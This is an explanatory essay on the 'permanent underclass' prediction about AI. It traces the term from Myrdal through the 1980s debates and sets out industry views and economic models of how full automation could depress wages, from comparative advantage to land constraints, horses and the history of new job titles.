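# AI and the permanent underclass: whether AI development deliberately concentrates power and leaves most people without economic value

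## The claim and where it came from

"Permanent underclass" means a lasting class of people whose labor has no market value and who live on what others choose to give them. Since about 2025, people in and around the technology industry have used the phrase for a prediction about artificial intelligence (AI). They usually predict that everyone has a few years to build wealth before AI and robots do all the work that now earns a wage. After that, people would stay in whatever class they were in. Owners of shares, land and machines would live on the returns, and everyone else would live on welfare. Some critics of the industry add that the companies building the technology want this result.

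People who repeat the prediction disagree about what would keep someone out of the underclass. The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that many in AI think only owning shares in a leading AI company will. They believe that people without shares will have no economic leverage, the bargaining power people have because employers and states need their work or taxes. Saxifrage's *Escape the Permanent Underclass* describes a version in which escape depends on access to more expensive AI. In that version, someone who does not learn enough on a $20-a-month AI subscription to justify the $200 one will never afford the $20,000 one, and will fall behind competitors who can. "The Normie Handbook for Escaping the Permanent Underclass", a viral self-help post, told workers to start automating their own tasks.

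The handbook's advice is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Full automation means that machines can do every paid task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Operating the machines is one of those tasks, so skill at it would protect nobody. The online magazine The Argument gave a different response to the handbook, arguing that AI tools change so fast that an early start gives little advantage, and that people who fear an underclass should go into politics. By May 2026, some people were using the phrase without reference to AI. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now* reproduces a post that applies it to Americans who failed to lock in a mortgage below 3 percent before 2022.

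### Myrdal's word and what became of it

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought "underclass" into American debate in the early 1960s, mainly through his book *Challenge to Affluence* (1963). According to the abstract of *From 'Underclass' to 'Undercaste'* (1993), Myrdal adapted an old-fashioned Swedish word for the lower class. He applied it to unemployed and underemployed Americans whom employers were ceasing to want at all.

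Myrdal blamed automation. A reviewer of the book described the mechanism in The New York Review of Books in October 1963. Demand for untrained labor was shrinking, so people who lost such work could no longer sell the same basic skills elsewhere, as displaced workers once had. They became "not only unemployed but unemployable". Because they had little to spend, they also held back the growth of the industries that had displaced them. Myrdal wanted retraining, redistribution through taxes, a higher minimum wage and large-scale public investment. The reviewer thought the program was sensible but found the book unsatisfying because Myrdal never explained who would vote or fight for the program.

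The forecast failed quickly. The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *READING*, a newsletter essay on Myrdal's book, notes that the following decade was among the strongest for growth in modern American history and that unemployment fell sharply. DeLong adds that Myrdal did not think machines alone produced mass unemployment. In Myrdal's view, Swedish firms automated because workers were scarce, and the state retrained and relocated anyone displaced. In the United States, large firms screened applicants by schooling and credentials, and the state did little for those they rejected.

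DeLong suspects that the long-run worry may still be right, and illustrates it with South Africa, where, he says, a rich, highly productive core has no use for the labor of most people around it. Unemployment there exceeds 30 percent. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything), is about 0.63. South Africa reached this point after decades of apartheid, so the comparison shows that such an economy can persist but is weak evidence about whether automation would create one.

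Meanwhile, the meaning of "underclass" changed. In the summer of 1977, after looters emptied shops during a blackout in New York, Time's *Destitute and desperate in the land of plenty* put the American underclass at 7 to 8 million people, perhaps 10 million. The magazine credited Myrdal with the term, then described a mostly Black and urban group marked by crime, welfare and values at odds with the majority's. In *The Invention of the "Underclass"* (2022), a history of the term, the sociologist Loïc Wacquant separates three conceptions. Myrdal defined the underclass by its position in the economy. Policy researchers and think tanks defined it by antisocial behavior, and their conception came to dominate. The sociologist William Julius Wilson developed a third, in which poor neighborhoods multiply the disadvantages of their residents. Wacquant dates the word's prominence from about 1977 to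 1997 and argues that it expressed the fears of the educated middle class more than it described any real group. Herbert Gans, another sociologist, had made a similar complaint in *The War Against the Poor*. According to Kirkus Reviews (1995), the book argued that "underclass" had become a label for "moral deficiencies" that lumped together welfare recipients, street criminals, school dropouts and illegal immigrants.

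Scholars at the time knew the concept was unsettled. *Defining and Measuring the Underclass* (Danziger, Ellwood and colleagues, 1989) recorded a dispute over why a growing share of young Black men had no regular job. The political scientist Lawrence Mead held that these men refused low-paid entry-level work, while Wilson held that economic change had cut them off from the networks through which people find work. Permanence was just as hard to establish. Only a third to a half of the officially poor stayed poor for many years, and the underclass was supposed to be even smaller.

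One broad definition in that volume covered poor people whose needs could not be met "by increased cash transfers alone". The AI prediction is nearly the reverse, because it concerns people who are able and willing to work. Cash would completely solve their lack of income, but someone else would decide whether they received it.

In 2026, City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, a conservative reply to Sun, used "underclass" in its 1980s sense, meaning people who could work but lived on welfare instead and were prone to crime and drug use. It argued that an AI-funded basic income would create such a class. It also disputed Sun's statement that the word became common in the 1960s as a name for factory workers left behind by automation. Sun is close to right about what Myrdal meant. But by Wacquant's dates the word spread widely only after 1977, when most people who used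 it meant something else, so City Journal has a point about how it became common.

### Opinion in San Francisco

The claim's recent revival began partly as a joke. Moneywise, citing a New Yorker report, traces the fear to an influential essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and describes how Silicon Valley meme accounts took it up. Some people who say they worry about joining the underclass earn six-figure salaries.

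Sun gave the phrase a much larger audience with *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass* (Sun, 2026), an essay that The New York Times published on April 30, 2026. She spent two and a half months on it and conducted more than 50 interviews with researchers, economists and policy specialists (Sun, 2026, *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*). Sun writes in the essay that most people she knows in the AI industry think "the median person is screwed". She found this view among people who fear AI and people who want it developed faster, and among both leftists and libertarians. They expect enormous growth and scientific progress, but also millions of lost jobs, less chance of moving up, and a transfer of wealth and power to AI companies and people who already own capital. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder, said his peers feel that this year is a person's "last chance to be a part of the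 innovation".

Sun's essay is good evidence that many of the people building AI believe something like the prediction, but much weaker evidence that the prediction is true. She did not conduct a survey, and she says that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario. Her sources were gloomier in private than on the record, which suggests that the industry's public optimism is partly for show, but outsiders cannot check what was said in private.

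Whether or not it is true, the belief leads some people to work for the companies they expect to create an underclass. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that people take AI jobs they find distasteful because they doubt there will be many later chances to make money.

### Amodei's "underclass"

The most prominent executive to use the word "underclass" is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, begins its account of jobs with farming. Early machines took over part of a farmer's work and made the rest more valuable. Economists call inputs that make each other more useful complements, and inputs that replace each other substitutes. If machines do 90 percent of a job, the worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent, so output per worker rises tenfold.

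When machines do a share *s* of a job, and the worker spends the whole day on what is left, output per worker is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). At 99 percent, output per worker is 100 times what it was, though this raises wages only if buyers want the extra output. At 100 percent the formula breaks down, because no human part remains. So a technology can complement labor for most of its history and replace it only at the end. Farming did reach that point, but farm workers could move to factories, and later generations to offices.

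Amodei says he would "bet pretty strongly" against workers adapting to AI as they did to earlier technologies. He argues that AI is improving faster than people can retrain, and that it covers so much of human thinking that it will also be good at whatever new jobs appear, which makes it a substitute for labor in general. He adds that developers train away its weaknesses, often within months, so the part of a job left to humans keeps shrinking.

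Amodei's remaining reason is that AI seems to advance from the bottom of the range of ability to the top. In programming, Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong. Earlier machines displaced people with particular skills, who could learn others, but AI might displace people of "lower intellectual ability", which is harder to change. Amodei fears that these people could form an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'".

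This idea is narrower than the one in the memes. The group is defined by ability, whereas in the memes it is defined by what people own when the window closes. It includes people on very low wages, whose work still has some market value, and the passage does not call it permanent. Sun writes that the group would grow as AI overtakes more people. The passage does not say this, but it is a fair inference from Amodei's later remark that AI will eventually be able to do everything.

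The evidence for the ladder is thin, consisting of programming and what Amodei describes as the first signs of the same progression in other office work. The ladder also fits awkwardly with his best-known forecast, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, because junior staff in finance, consulting and law are generally not people of low ability. Perhaps AI overtakes the weakest workers within each occupation first, whatever their rank in the population. The early losers would then vary in ability, and many of them could do other work for a while. Amodei hedges more than his readers tend to, and says at the start of the essay that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

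### Income, dependence and status

A country's labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, and its capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets such as companies, buildings and machines. If a country has an income of 100 and a labor share of 60 percent, workers receive 60. If machines then triple the income and the labor share falls to 30 percent, workers receive 90, so they are better off than before despite having a smaller share. A falling labor share is therefore not enough to produce an underclass. For that, the absolute amount that employers will pay for most people's work has to fall close to nothing.

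Even then, having no economic value does not by itself put someone in an underclass. Suppose a woman inherits a large portfolio, has never held a job, and no employer would hire her. Her economic value, meaning what others will pay for her work, is zero. (The term does not refer to moral worth.) Yet nobody would place her in an underclass. "Underclass" can refer to low income, dependence on other people's choices, or low status, and none of these applies to her. She lives on what other people and their machines produce, but she has a legal claim to it, so the companies that pay her dividends are not doing her a favor.

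Low income, dependence and low status do not always occur together. A woman living on an allowance that her father can stop whenever he likes may have a high income and high social standing, yet she is dependent. A farmer who grows barely enough on his own land has a low income but depends on nobody's goodwill. Elderly widows made up part of the long-term poor in the 1980s but did not have low status. Danziger and colleagues point out that researchers did not count them in the underclass, because they did not behave in ways that others condemned.

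In 1989, the sociologist Martha Van Haitsma defined the underclass as people weakly connected to the formal labor force whose social surroundings keep them that way. That description alone would include many people with trust funds, but she excluded them by also considering whether a person's income was legitimate and steady.

In the AI prediction, "underclass" mainly refers to dependence. A government could end low income with a large enough payment, but people would still be dependent if they had no way to defend that payment when someone proposed cutting it. The Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright described the American underclass in similar terms decades earlier. He argued that employers need workers because they exploit them, while nobody needs the labor of the underclass, whose members can cause disruption through crime and disorder but not by withholding work.

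### Six premises

Put in order, the full claim has six parts:

1. Machines will do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can.
2. No comparable amount of new work will appear for people to do.
3. The income that used to be wages will go to a small number of owners.
4. People without wages will lose the power to claim a share of it.
5. Nobody will be able to reverse the division afterwards.
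6. The people who build the machines intend this outcome.

The first five premises together describe a permanent underclass, and the claim needs all of them. For instance, the first two could hold while most people owned shares in the machines and lived on the income. The sixth premise is logically separate, because an underclass could arise without anyone wanting it, and a company could try to create one and fail.

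Many people who run AI companies support the first premise. According to Sun, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that AI would be able to do almost any job within decades. Amodei expects it sooner. The economist Anton Korinek, who is affiliated with the University of Virginia and Anthropic, thinks no human job is safe in the long run.

They disagree about the second premise. The economist David Autor of MIT expects new industries to meet new wants, as they always have, and City Journal argues the same on the grounds that human wants have no limit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is hopeful for a different reason. He says society can decide to use money from AI to employ many more teachers and nurses at much better pay. His colleague Amodei accepts that a human touch may matter in some jobs but doubts that there are enough such jobs to employ nearly everyone.

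Altman and Amodei both accept the premise about ownership as a forecast of what happens if governments do nothing. Altman predicted that power would shift from labor to capital, and proposed taxing land and the shares of AI companies. Amodei foresees personal fortunes well into the trillions of dollars and also wants higher taxes on the rich. He comes closest to accepting the fourth premise too, since he worries that democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people. Alex Karp, who heads the data company Palantir, seems to assume that ordinary people will keep some political power, since he warned in March 2026 that the country "could blow up politically" over AI.

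Almost none of these speakers accepts the fifth premise. Clark told Sun that a permanent underclass is "basically a societal choice", and Sun calls it a policy choice. Altman's proposed taxes would make no sense if the outcome were already fixed. The programmer and writer swyx accepts that an underclass will exist and that gaps will widen, and objects only to the word "permanent" as fatalistic. The belief that the underclass will be permanent comes mainly from the memes and from the anxious young workers who share them.

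Almost all technology leaders reject the sixth premise. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that power had become concentrated in a few AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that he was uncomfortable with it. Mechanize, a start-up whose stated mission is to "enable the full automation of the economy", comes closest to affirming the premise. Its founders intend the first premise to come true, but nothing Sun quotes from them expresses a wish for the other four. They regard full automation as inevitable and believe they can choose only whether to hasten it.

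Denials from executives are weak evidence, since hardly anyone would admit to such a plan and executives have a commercial reason to sound reassuring. Noah Smith, an economics writer quoted in Precariat Musings' *AI's permanent underclass problem* (2026), said in May 2026 that threatening to put people on welfare forever had been a bad sales pitch, and that it made sense for the industry to start promising jobs instead.

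Sun herself thinks market competition could produce an underclass without anyone aiming at it, and that the persistence of the idea in Silicon Valley shows how much harm the companies will tolerate to reach their goal. This charge is milder than an allegation of a plot, and harder to dismiss. Philosophers and lawyers distinguish between intending a result and foreseeing and accepting it. Several industry leaders continue to build AI even though their own statements indicate that they foresee an underclass as the likely result if governments do not act.

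## How machines could make human labor worth little

An employer will not pay a worker more than the work brings in, or more than it would cost to get the same work done another way. In the past, the alternative was usually to hire someone else. If a machine can do the whole job, pay cannot rise above the cost of running the machine.

### Part of a job and all of a job

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist reads scans, but also talks to patients, works with other doctors and decides whether an abnormality needs treatment. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* cites research in which algorithms read chest X-rays better than radiologists, and notes that the rest of the job still needs a person.

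Automating one task affects pay in two opposite ways. If AI reads the scans, each radiologist can see more patients, so an hour of the remaining work brings in more. Economists call this the productivity effect. But radiologists also spend the freed hours on the remaining tasks, and the extra supply of labor pushes pay down, which is called the displacement effect. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how the balance changes on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, wages rise while machines do few tasks, because the productivity effect is larger. Once machines do most tasks, displaced workers crowd into the few that are left, and wages fall.

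If a machine can do everything a radiologist does and costs $5 a patient, a radiologist cannot charge more than $5 for the same service, however long the training took. Moving to a new occupation would not help if machines could do that too. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old elementary tasks. Writing instructions for an AI model, for example, involves defining a goal, drafting a request, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before such models existed.

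### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will always have work because they will always have a comparative advantage in something. In trade theory, a person has a comparative advantage in producing something if they give up less of other things to produce it than someone else would, even if that other person is better at producing everything.

Suppose an hour of computing produces either 100 reports or 20 lessons, and an hour of a person's time produces one report or one lesson. The machine is far better at both, but each lesson it teaches takes time in which it could have written five reports, while a person who teaches a lesson gives up only one report. The person should therefore teach. Each lesson she teaches frees the machine to write five more reports, so she adds something useful however good the machine is.

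A worker can keep her comparative advantage in teaching even as her pay falls below what she needs to live on. Suppose she can teach one lesson or write one report in an hour. If computing rents for $40 an hour, a machine-made lesson costs $2 and a machine-made report costs 40 cents. Nobody will pay her more than $2 for a lesson of the same quality, and she will not accept less than 40 cents, because she could earn that by writing a report. If the rent falls to $4 an hour, the most she can charge for a lesson falls to 20 cents, but her comparative advantage does not change. To cover $30 a day for food and a room, she would have to teach for 15 hours a day at $2 an hour, and for 150 hours at 20 cents.

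So people would always have something to do, but it might not pay a living wage. As a commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out, AI only has to be cheaper than keeping a person alive to make human labor unviable. Jobs would disappear before pay got that low, because an employer also has to supervise a worker, provide somewhere to work and accept the risk of mistakes. If this costs more than 20 cents an hour, even a teacher who works for free is too expensive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Dos Capital* that people might add nothing once an employer counts the costs.

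The teacher's lower pay, however, still buys as many reports. Her $2 buys five when computing costs $40 an hour, and her 20 cents buys five when it costs $4. That is five times as many as she could write herself. Measured in things that machines make, her pay has not fallen. She becomes poorer only in things that cheap computing does not make cheaper, such as a room or the land used to grow her food.

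### Whether computing will stay scarce

The rent on computing might also stay high. Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, made the best-known version of this argument and reposted it with clarifications two years later. In Smith's example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. The same computing could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would forgo an extra $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job despite being much worse at it. Likewise, if an hour of computing could earn $4,000 in engineering, nobody would rent it out for less. A machine-made lesson would then cost $200, and a human teacher could charge nearly as much.

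Technologists often tell Smith that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that as AI produces more, society will grow richer and bid more for AI's best uses, so the cost of diverting AI to lesser ones will rise "without limit". This goes too far, because rent depends on what one more hour of computing can earn, and once the best uses have all the computing they need, the next hour goes to something less valuable. In a formal model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, the value of an extra unit of computing falls as the supply grows, then levels off above zero. That supports Smith's claim that the rent never disappears, but not that it keeps rising.

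The research group Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 (*Economic impact of AI*). At that rate, a $2 lesson would cost about 15 cents a year later. But in October, Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run only 33 to 171 million agents at once if the agents used the most advanced models. The world has several billion workers, so the best AI may well be scarce for some time. The same chips could run billions of agents that use efficient open models, so Smith's protection would fail first for people whose work a cheaper model can do.

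Manufacturers can also respond to high rents by making more chips. Korinek and Suh analyze a case in which AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks before anyone has built the computers to run it. Computing is very profitable at first, but the profits attract investment until computing earns no more than other kinds of capital. Smith replies that chips are hard to make, and that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. The adjustment is therefore likely to take a long time, which makes his argument stronger for the coming years than for the long run.

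### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a threshold, which rises as technology improves. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of any one of them holds back production.

Let *K* be the amount of capital (the machines), *L* the amount of labor, and *Φ* the share of tasks that machines can do. Labor stays scarce as long as

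*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*).

Workers earn more than machines only while each automated task has more machines working on it than each human task has people, because the human tasks are then the bottleneck. When that stops being true, there are more workers than the human tasks need. Some of them take up work that machines can also do, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns for the same output.

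Wages can fall suddenly. In one illustration, the economy has ten units of capital for every unit of labor, and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Wages climb to almost seven times what they would be without automation, peaking when machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent of tasks. Smith reads the model as showing that labor complements machines right up to the last task, but that is true only if capital is extremely abundant. With equal amounts of capital and labor, workers lose their advantage when machines can do half the tasks.

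Automation raises the right-hand side of the inequality, while investment in more machines raises the left, so wages depend on which side rises faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. In the AGI scenarios, they assume full automation takes 5 or 20 years because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave that range in 2023.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
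| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but some remain out of reach | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The result depends on whether some tasks stay out of reach of machines forever. If they do, wages can grow indefinitely, provided automation is not too fast. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than about 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. That limit is high because the model's capital stock eventually grows by 18 percent a year, far faster than in any rich country today. If no task stays out of reach, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh take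 this possibility seriously because the brain's computing capacity is finite, so human tasks cannot be infinitely complex.

With the same values, the "collapse" leaves wages at a little over a third of their starting level, which for many workers in rich countries would mean hardship but not starvation. In a version of the model where AI also does research, productivity rises so fast that wages grow again, even though workers are no longer scarce. A government could also keep wages growing by holding automation back, but the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

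When Korinek and Suh let skill vary between workers, the least skilled lose their premium first, and a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. This resembles Amodei's fear that AI will overtake the least able people first and then move up. But the model assumes that workers differ only in the hardest task they can do and that machines advance from easy tasks to hard ones, so its result is not separate evidence for that fear.

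### The computing needed to replace a person

Restrepo's model starts from full automation and asks where wages settle. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. In the long run, the pay of workers who compete with AI is

wage = value of a unit of computing × units of computing needed to replace the worker.

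The teacher's pay equals the value of the computing her work saves. Her lesson saves a twentieth of an hour of computing, which is worth $2 when computing rents for $40 an hour. A report would save only a hundredth of an hour, worth 40 cents, so teaching is the better choice.

Restrepo also explains why an economy would use machines for teaching. If all new computing went into reports, reports would pile up while the number of lessons stayed fixed. An economy that needs more lessons to grow would have to put some computing into teaching, and the cost of a machine-made lesson would then set the price of lessons. Restrepo calls work that growth depends on bottleneck work, and suggests food and energy production, science and national defense as examples. An economy can grow without more of what he calls supplementary work, which may include hospitality and the arts. People might keep these jobs,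 but their pay would be limited, because above a certain wage it would be worth using machines instead.

The ceiling on what labor is worth depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. By that measure, the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so replacing a person would be very expensive. But Epoch AI's estimate of tens of millions of agents by the end of 2027 suggests that AI can do much useful work with far less computing than a brain seems to use. The comparison is rough because today's agents cannot do everything a person can, but it suggests that the brain figures greatly overstate what many workers' labor would be worth.

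Restrepo nevertheless concludes that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce what they did before AGI. If markets already use labor in the best way, the move cannot increase total output, so the workers must have been producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone.

This conclusion depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need farmland and energy, and would have to outbid the owners of AI for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that wages and land rents added together would still rise. Tenants could still be worse off, because they earn wages but pay rent. Restrepo also compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing at all. Workers could earn more than in that economy and still earn much less than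 they did shortly before full automation, when their skills were scarce. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages collapse to exactly what workers would earn if machines could do nothing.

This result could come gradually or in sudden steps. If computing power is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough affects a whole group of workers at once. When machines learn the last task that a group can do, its members immediately lose all the extra pay they earned because their skills were scarce.

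The title refers to how much the economy depends on workers, which the wage figures do not capture. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". In this model, people could earn decent wages and still have no economic leverage.

### Land, energy and subsistence

Adding land to either model makes the outlook for wages worse. The researcher Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for national output:

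*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labor (people and AI workers together), *K* is capital and *W* is land. The wage equals *a* × *Y*/*L*. Suppose land receives 10 percent of national income, so *c* is 0.1, and labor and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same. Output then grows about 500-fold, half as much as labor, so the wage halves. The rent on an acre also grows about 500-fold, so an hour's pay buys a thousandth as much land as before.

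People could survive on half of today's wage, but they might not survive if land became a thousand times harder to afford, because they need land for housing and food. Better technology in general would not solve this, since in the formula it raises rents as much as wages. Technology that grew far more food per acre would help, and so would a law reserving land for people.

Barnett notes that before the Industrial Revolution, population growth kept pushing wages down to subsistence, the minimum needed to stay alive. Wages could not stay below that level, because people starved and the shortage of workers raised wages again. AI workers would remove that limit. If AI can do every job, wages could fall as low as the cost of running it, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

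Barnett guesses, without using a model, that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. The 20-year estimate rests mainly on AI workers multiplying faster than the factories, roads and railways they would need to be productive. The 100-year estimate rests on technological progress slowing down. Barnett argues for a slowdown by calculating that growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This shows that progress must slow eventually, but gives little reason to expect it to slow within a century, unless AI research makes most of the possible discoveries by then.

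Korinek and Suh reach a similar result without assuming that AI can do everything. They add a fixed input, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after about 25, even though some tasks always remain for people. The fixed input keeps capital from growing fast enough to keep up with automation. This version leaves out AI's contribution to research, which would push wages up, and Korinek and Suh did not build a model that includes both effects.

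Smith accepts that competition for land and energy is the real danger. He thinks comparative advantage protects people only when AI needs something that people do not, such as chips. AI and people both need energy, and if AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, most people could not afford fuel or food. As a smaller precedent, Smith points to agribusiness using most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households run short. He thinks governments would step in before people starved, and in 2026 he supported some legal limit on the land and energy that data centers can use.

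Low wages mean poverty only for people who have no other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay published by Mechanize, predicts that full automation will probably lower wages but make most people much better off through other income, such as investment returns.

### Horses

People who expect wages to collapse often point to horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses per person in England and later the United States held steady or rose for about 600 years before 1900, and people who predicted that technology would replace horses were repeatedly wrong. Then the combustion engine arrived, which could do almost everything a working horse did. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) dates "peak horse" in the United States to the 1910s. After that, the work of an additional horse was worth less than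 the cost of its feed and care.

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land under city stables and the time people spent looking after the animals became more valuable in other uses. Comparative advantage therefore does not guarantee a living. The case also shows that centuries of steady demand do not prove that demand will last, since a technology that replaces nearly all uses of a worker can have the opposite effect from one that replaces only some. It does not show that AI will replace nearly all uses of human labor.

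In *What About The Horses?*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues that AGI will not make human labor worthless. He says that engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people. People can also use new technology and capital to become more productive, which horses could not. These are good reasons to doubt that full automation is close, but they would be weaker after it happened. A machine could then use the new tools as well as any person, and its cost would limit what a person could charge for the same work.

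Tabarrok adds that people own the AI and will spend their gains on things that other people make. This is a real difference from horses, which owned nothing. But ownership helps only those who have it, and their spending raises wages only if they want relational work, meaning work that buyers value partly because a human does it.

The economist Brian Albrecht objects to the comparison for another reason. In a passage quoted in *AI and the future of labor demand* (2026), he points out that demand for human labor would reach zero only if no money spent anywhere passed "through a human hand" at any point in the supply chain. That is hard to imagine, but demand for horses did not reach zero either. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, though far fewer. A person paid 20 cents an hour would still have some value to employers, but would depend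 on other income almost as much as someone who earned nothing.

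## Whether new kinds of work would replace the old

In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture, according to Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, an essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Two hundred years later, about 1 percent did, and people had moved into new kinds of work that paid much more. Thompson argues that people will find work after AI too, even though nobody can imagine it yet, just as nobody in 1810 could have imagined a professional podcaster.

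### From cheap goods to new jobs

Optimists can explain why this happened. Suppose a household earns $100 a day and spends $60 on food. If farm machines halve the price of food, the household can eat as well as before for $30 and spend the other $30 on things like restaurant meals, haircuts or piano lessons. Someone has to cook, cut hair and teach. The farm workers lose their jobs, but the money that used to pay them now pays other people. The lump-of-labor fallacy is economists' name for the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work.

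The economist Alex Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago who also directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, has made the most detailed case that AI will have the same effect. In *What will be scarce?*, he cites an estimate that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of the historical movement of work from farms to factories to services. As people got richer, they mostly wanted different things rather than more food. Changes in relative prices account for the rest of the shift. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so haircuts become expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Imas thinks it would be welcome after AI, because the extra money would go to workers.

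For all this to happen, the savings have to reach people who will spend them, and what those people buy has to need workers.

The English economist David Ricardo first expected machinery to benefit everyone by lowering prices, but around 1820 he decided it would cause mass unemployment and unrest. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said Ricardo was right that machines would take jobs but did not foresee that people would spend the money they saved on services. The share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is now close to its record high. Imas added that this outcome was not obvious in advance, because people could have bought more machine-made goods instead.

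### New job titles since 1940

The best measurements of new work come from the US census, which asks people to write down their job. Clerks keep an index of about 35,000 job titles and add a title when enough people report it. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of the index up to 2018 and excluded titles that only reworded old ones. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

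Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added to the census list since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in factory production. A new title does not always mean a new kind of work, so Imas, like many optimists, goes too far in concluding from this estimate that six out of ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. Restaurants employed sommeliers long before the census added the title in 2010, but there were too few of them to list. Many new titles cover specialists within an old trade, such as electricians who install solar panels. The 60 percent is also approximate, because the census does not count workers by title. If half the titles in an occupation were new, Autor and colleagues assumed that half its workers held them.

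They also investigated where new work comes from by comparing the text of American patents with job descriptions. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled workers' tasks, such as a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing that matched the work of mail handlers. They classed it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, such as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails that matched the services of nail technicians. In the occupations affected, augmentation led to new job titles and higher employment, while automation reduced employment and led to no new titles.

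This is consistent with the optimists' view, since they expect the new jobs to appear in other occupations, wherever people spend the money they save. Autor and colleagues find some support for that. New job titles appeared faster in occupations where population changes such as aging raised demand, and more slowly in those that lost business to Chinese imports. But their results also mean that a technology can destroy work without creating any in related occupations.

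The trend since 1980 is less encouraging. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, people with degrees have mostly found new work in professional jobs, and people without them in low-paid personal and health services. Automation also seems to reduce demand for labor more than it used to, while augmentation does not seem to raise it more. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

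### What happened to telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, AT&T replaced most of them with dial telephones and mechanical switches, one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used this staggered change as a natural experiment. They compared census records from 2,846 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

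After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T hired from, disappeared at once. Yet later groups of young women were just as likely to have jobs. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or waitresses, who earned less. Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work that appeared because workers were available.

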